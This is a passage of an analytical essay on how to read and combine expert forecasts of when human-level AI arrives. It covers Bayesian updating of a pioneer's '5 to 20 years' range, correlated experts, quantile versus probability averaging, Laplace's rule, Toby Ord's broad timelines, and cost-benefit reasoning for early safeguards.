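$$\frac{F(t) - F(3)}{1 - F(3)}$$

With a spread of 0.42, the chance of arrival in the first three years was only 0.2%, so three years without it provide almost no evidence about the date. The forecast dates stay the same, and the remaining wait shortens to between 2 and 17 years, with a median of 7. With a spread of 1.03, the chance was 12%, so three years without arrival are mild evidence for a later date. The remaining wait is then between about 8 months and 55 years, with a median of 8.7 years, which puts the median date 1.7 years later than before.

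Neither curve gives "5 to 20 years" again. A pioneer who repeats that range after three years has made a new forecast, because both end dates are now three years later. The pioneer may have a good reason for the change, such as slower progress than expected, but should state it. According to Fortune, Hinton repeated his 2023 range in August 2025, four months after telling an interviewer that AGI could arrive in 10 years or less. Anyone keeping score should count these as three separate forecasts.

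Somebody who says "5 to 20 years" every year until the machine arrives will be wrong during the last five years, when people most need the warning. Believing that the machine has the same chance of arriving each year would not justify repeating that range. If the median wait is 10 years, the 90% range under a constant chance runs from about 9 months to 43 years, so there would be no reason to start it at 5 years.

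### Five pioneers who agree

A range of "5 to 20 years" looks more secure if five pioneers all give it. If their errors were independent, averaging the five forecasts would divide the spread by $\sqrt{5}$, from 1.03 to 0.46, and the corrected 90% range would shrink to about 5 to 21 years, almost canceling the correction for overconfidence.

Pioneers do not make independent errors. They read the same papers, worked in one another's laboratories and watched the same models improve. Hinton became more worried in November 2026 after hearing the researcher Paul Christiano's estimate, so anyone who counts both men's opinions is partly counting Christiano twice. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If $n$ experts are equally accurate and every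 pair's errors have the same correlation $r$, that smaller number is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Five pioneers whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to $5 / 3.8$, or about 1.3, independent forecasters. The corrected 90% range is then roughly 2 to 44 years, only a little narrower than for one pioneer. Asking a hundred pioneers would raise the equivalent number to 1.42, and it can never exceed $1/0.7$, or about 1.43.

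Nobody has measured this correlation for AI pioneers, so 0.7 is another assumption. Broomell and Budescu collect figures from other fields in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of doctors found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic models found 0.82 to 0.96. Some of these figures may not suit the formula, which needs the correlation between errors, because two people's forecasts can also move together when both are right.

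The formula can help in choosing whom to ask next. A sixth pioneer would raise the effective number from 1.32 to 1.33. Someone whose errors were unrelated to the pioneers' would add 1, or 0.5 if that person's errors had twice the variance of the pioneers'. Broomell and Budescu cite a similar result by Robin Hogarth, who found that a new expert who thinks differently can help a group more than the most accurate one available. An economist or a historian of technology with a mediocre record may therefore be more useful here than another famous computer scientist, but it is hard to find one who has not already read the pioneers' forecasts.

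### Combining people who disagree

Suppose a sceptic's 90% range for a technology's arrival is 20 to 80 years and the pioneer's is 5 to 20. The easiest way to combine them is to average the ends of the ranges, which gives 12.5 to 50 years. Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities of arrival by each date instead gives a 90% range of about 6 to 69 years. For example, the pioneer gives arrival within ten years a 50% chance and the sceptic gives it almost none, so the average is 25%.

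Averaging the ends of the range leaves only a 1.5% chance of arrival within ten years, although one of the two experts put that chance at 50%. Averaging would nearly rule out that possibility however far apart the experts were.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, proved that averaging experts' dates at each level of probability always gives a sharper forecast than averaging their probabilities. They argue that the forecast can also be better, using economists' forecasts of growth and inflation as their test case. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested this method on 49 panels of experts in many fields and found that its sharper forecasts were usually less well calibrated. By the usual statistical test, they were miscalibrated in 28 of the 49 panels, and severely so in 15,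 while averaging probabilities failed in only 2.

Weighting experts by their scores on test questions failed in 3 panels, so it was about as well calibrated as the plain average of probabilities, and it scored twice as high for narrowness. This comparison is biased toward weighting because Cooke judged it on the same questions used to set the weights, but weighting also did better in the earlier test on held-back questions.

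When the pioneer's and the sceptic's forecasts are combined, the result depends almost entirely on the weights. The combined chance of arrival within ten years is 40% if the pioneer gets 80% of the weight, but 10% if the pioneer gets 20%. Setting the weights from a track record would require test questions that predict skill at dating inventions decades ahead, and nobody has found any. Equal weights are less efficient, but they do not require guessing who is the better forecaster.

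### Defer, discount or admit ignorance

In an essay for TIME, Hinton appeals to what "most experts" believe about AI over the next 20 years. The best argument for deferring to specialists is that they notice things outsiders miss. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts thought rapid progress more than twice as likely as superforecasters did, and it happened. But Hinton's own forecast moved decades closer between 2015 and 2023, and a government that deferred to him both times would have had to throw out its first plan after eight years. Most experts probably don't agree with him either. In the largest survey of AI researchers, even the earlier of the two combined forecasts did not reach a 50% chance until 2047.

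Jensen Huang of Nvidia would discount Hinton because of his record. According to Constantin, Huang said "Enough predictions" and called Hinton's estimate of the chance of human extinction "not grounded on science". His objection gives planners no alternative estimate. A better reason to discount Hinton is that simple rules, such as assuming that the trend will continue, beat most of Tetlock's political experts and the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

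One simple rule uses only how long people have been trying. If a thing has failed to happen in $n$ years, and we knew nothing about its yearly chance beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that it happens in the next $m$ years as

$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

If we estimate the odds only from how long people have tried without success, the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop give human-level AI a 7% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 22% chance within 20. If we start counting in 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition, the same rule gives 25% and 57%. The rule was supposed to avoid judgements about AI, but choosing the starting year requires one. Extending recent trends can give far earlier dates, as it did for the AI Futures Project. People who agree to disregard the pioneers' forecasts can therefore still disagree by decades about when human-level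 AI will arrive.

The philosopher Toby Ord treats a wide range as an admission that nobody knows. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, he argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and that many of them are very unsure themselves. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of "AI 2027" and a leading believer in early dates. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become as good as top experts at virtually every mental task, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and thinks that would be a fairer summary than "four years".

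Ord's own 80% range is 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. His milestone is AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. He rightly admits that "no idea" undersells such a forecast, which still gives a 10% chance of reaching the milestone within three years. The weakness of his position is that a range this wide is compatible with almost any evidence. He still gave 2038 in a later interview with Robert Wiblin.

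### Decisions that depend on the early end

Some precautions are useful only if people take them before the technology arrives. For these, the chance of an early arrival matters more than the median, and estimates of that chance depend heavily on how one reads the range.

| How to treat "5 to 20 years" | Chance within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a 90% range | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |
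| As an 80% range | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| As a range that holds half the time | 12% | 25% | 75% |
| Ignore it and count from 1956 | 4% | 7% | 22% |
| Ignore it and count from 2012 | 17% | 25% | 57% |
| Ord's own forecast, for his milestone | 10% | about 20% | not given |

Doubting an expert's range makes very early dates more likely as well as late ones, though people who dismiss the pioneers as overconfident often forget the early dates. Someone who ignores the pioneer's forecast and counts from 1956 would give the technology about twenty times the chance of arriving in the next three years as someone who takes the forecast literally. The people who take it most literally therefore have the least reason to prepare for those years.

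Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on a safeguard that will save $20 billion if human-level AI arrives within five years and nothing if it arrives later. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of arrival within five years is above 5%. The chance is exactly 5% on the literal reading, so the government would only break even, but it is higher in every other row of the table. If the safeguard would save only $5 billion, the chance has to be above 20%. The decision then depends on which row is used, so it would be worth debating how overconfident pioneers are.

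Hinton makes a similar argument without the calculations. According to Constantin, he told *The Guardian* that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that if AI takes over there is no second chance. He was talking about whether a catastrophe will happen, not when, and a passenger who refuses a bus can usually catch another. Giving up or delaying a useful technology is a much greater loss, so a 10% risk does not by itself determine whether to do so. Field reports that Christiano sees "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months". A planner who took "5 to 20 years" as a literal 90% range would have to treat risks that soon as practically impossible.

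Forethought describes two mistakes officials make with wide ranges. One is to pick a convenient date on the grounds that experts consider it credible. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for experts to agree, which will probably not happen until it is too late to do much.

A wide range is also a reason not to plan only for an early arrival. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. Under the corrected version of the pioneer's range, the reduction would be a quarter. Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects like this, while governments and universities do too little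 to prepare for an early arrival. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* disagreed about the slow projects, arguing that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early.

Another post on that forum, *Enough about AI timelines*, recommends plans that work whatever the date, such as a pause in AI development, and warns that a plan which changes with every new model is too fragile. That advice suits measures that impose little burden, such as requiring companies to report accidents, but a pause depends on the date more than the post acknowledges. If the danger is forty years away, pausing now delays the benefits for decades or exhausts public patience long before the danger arrives.
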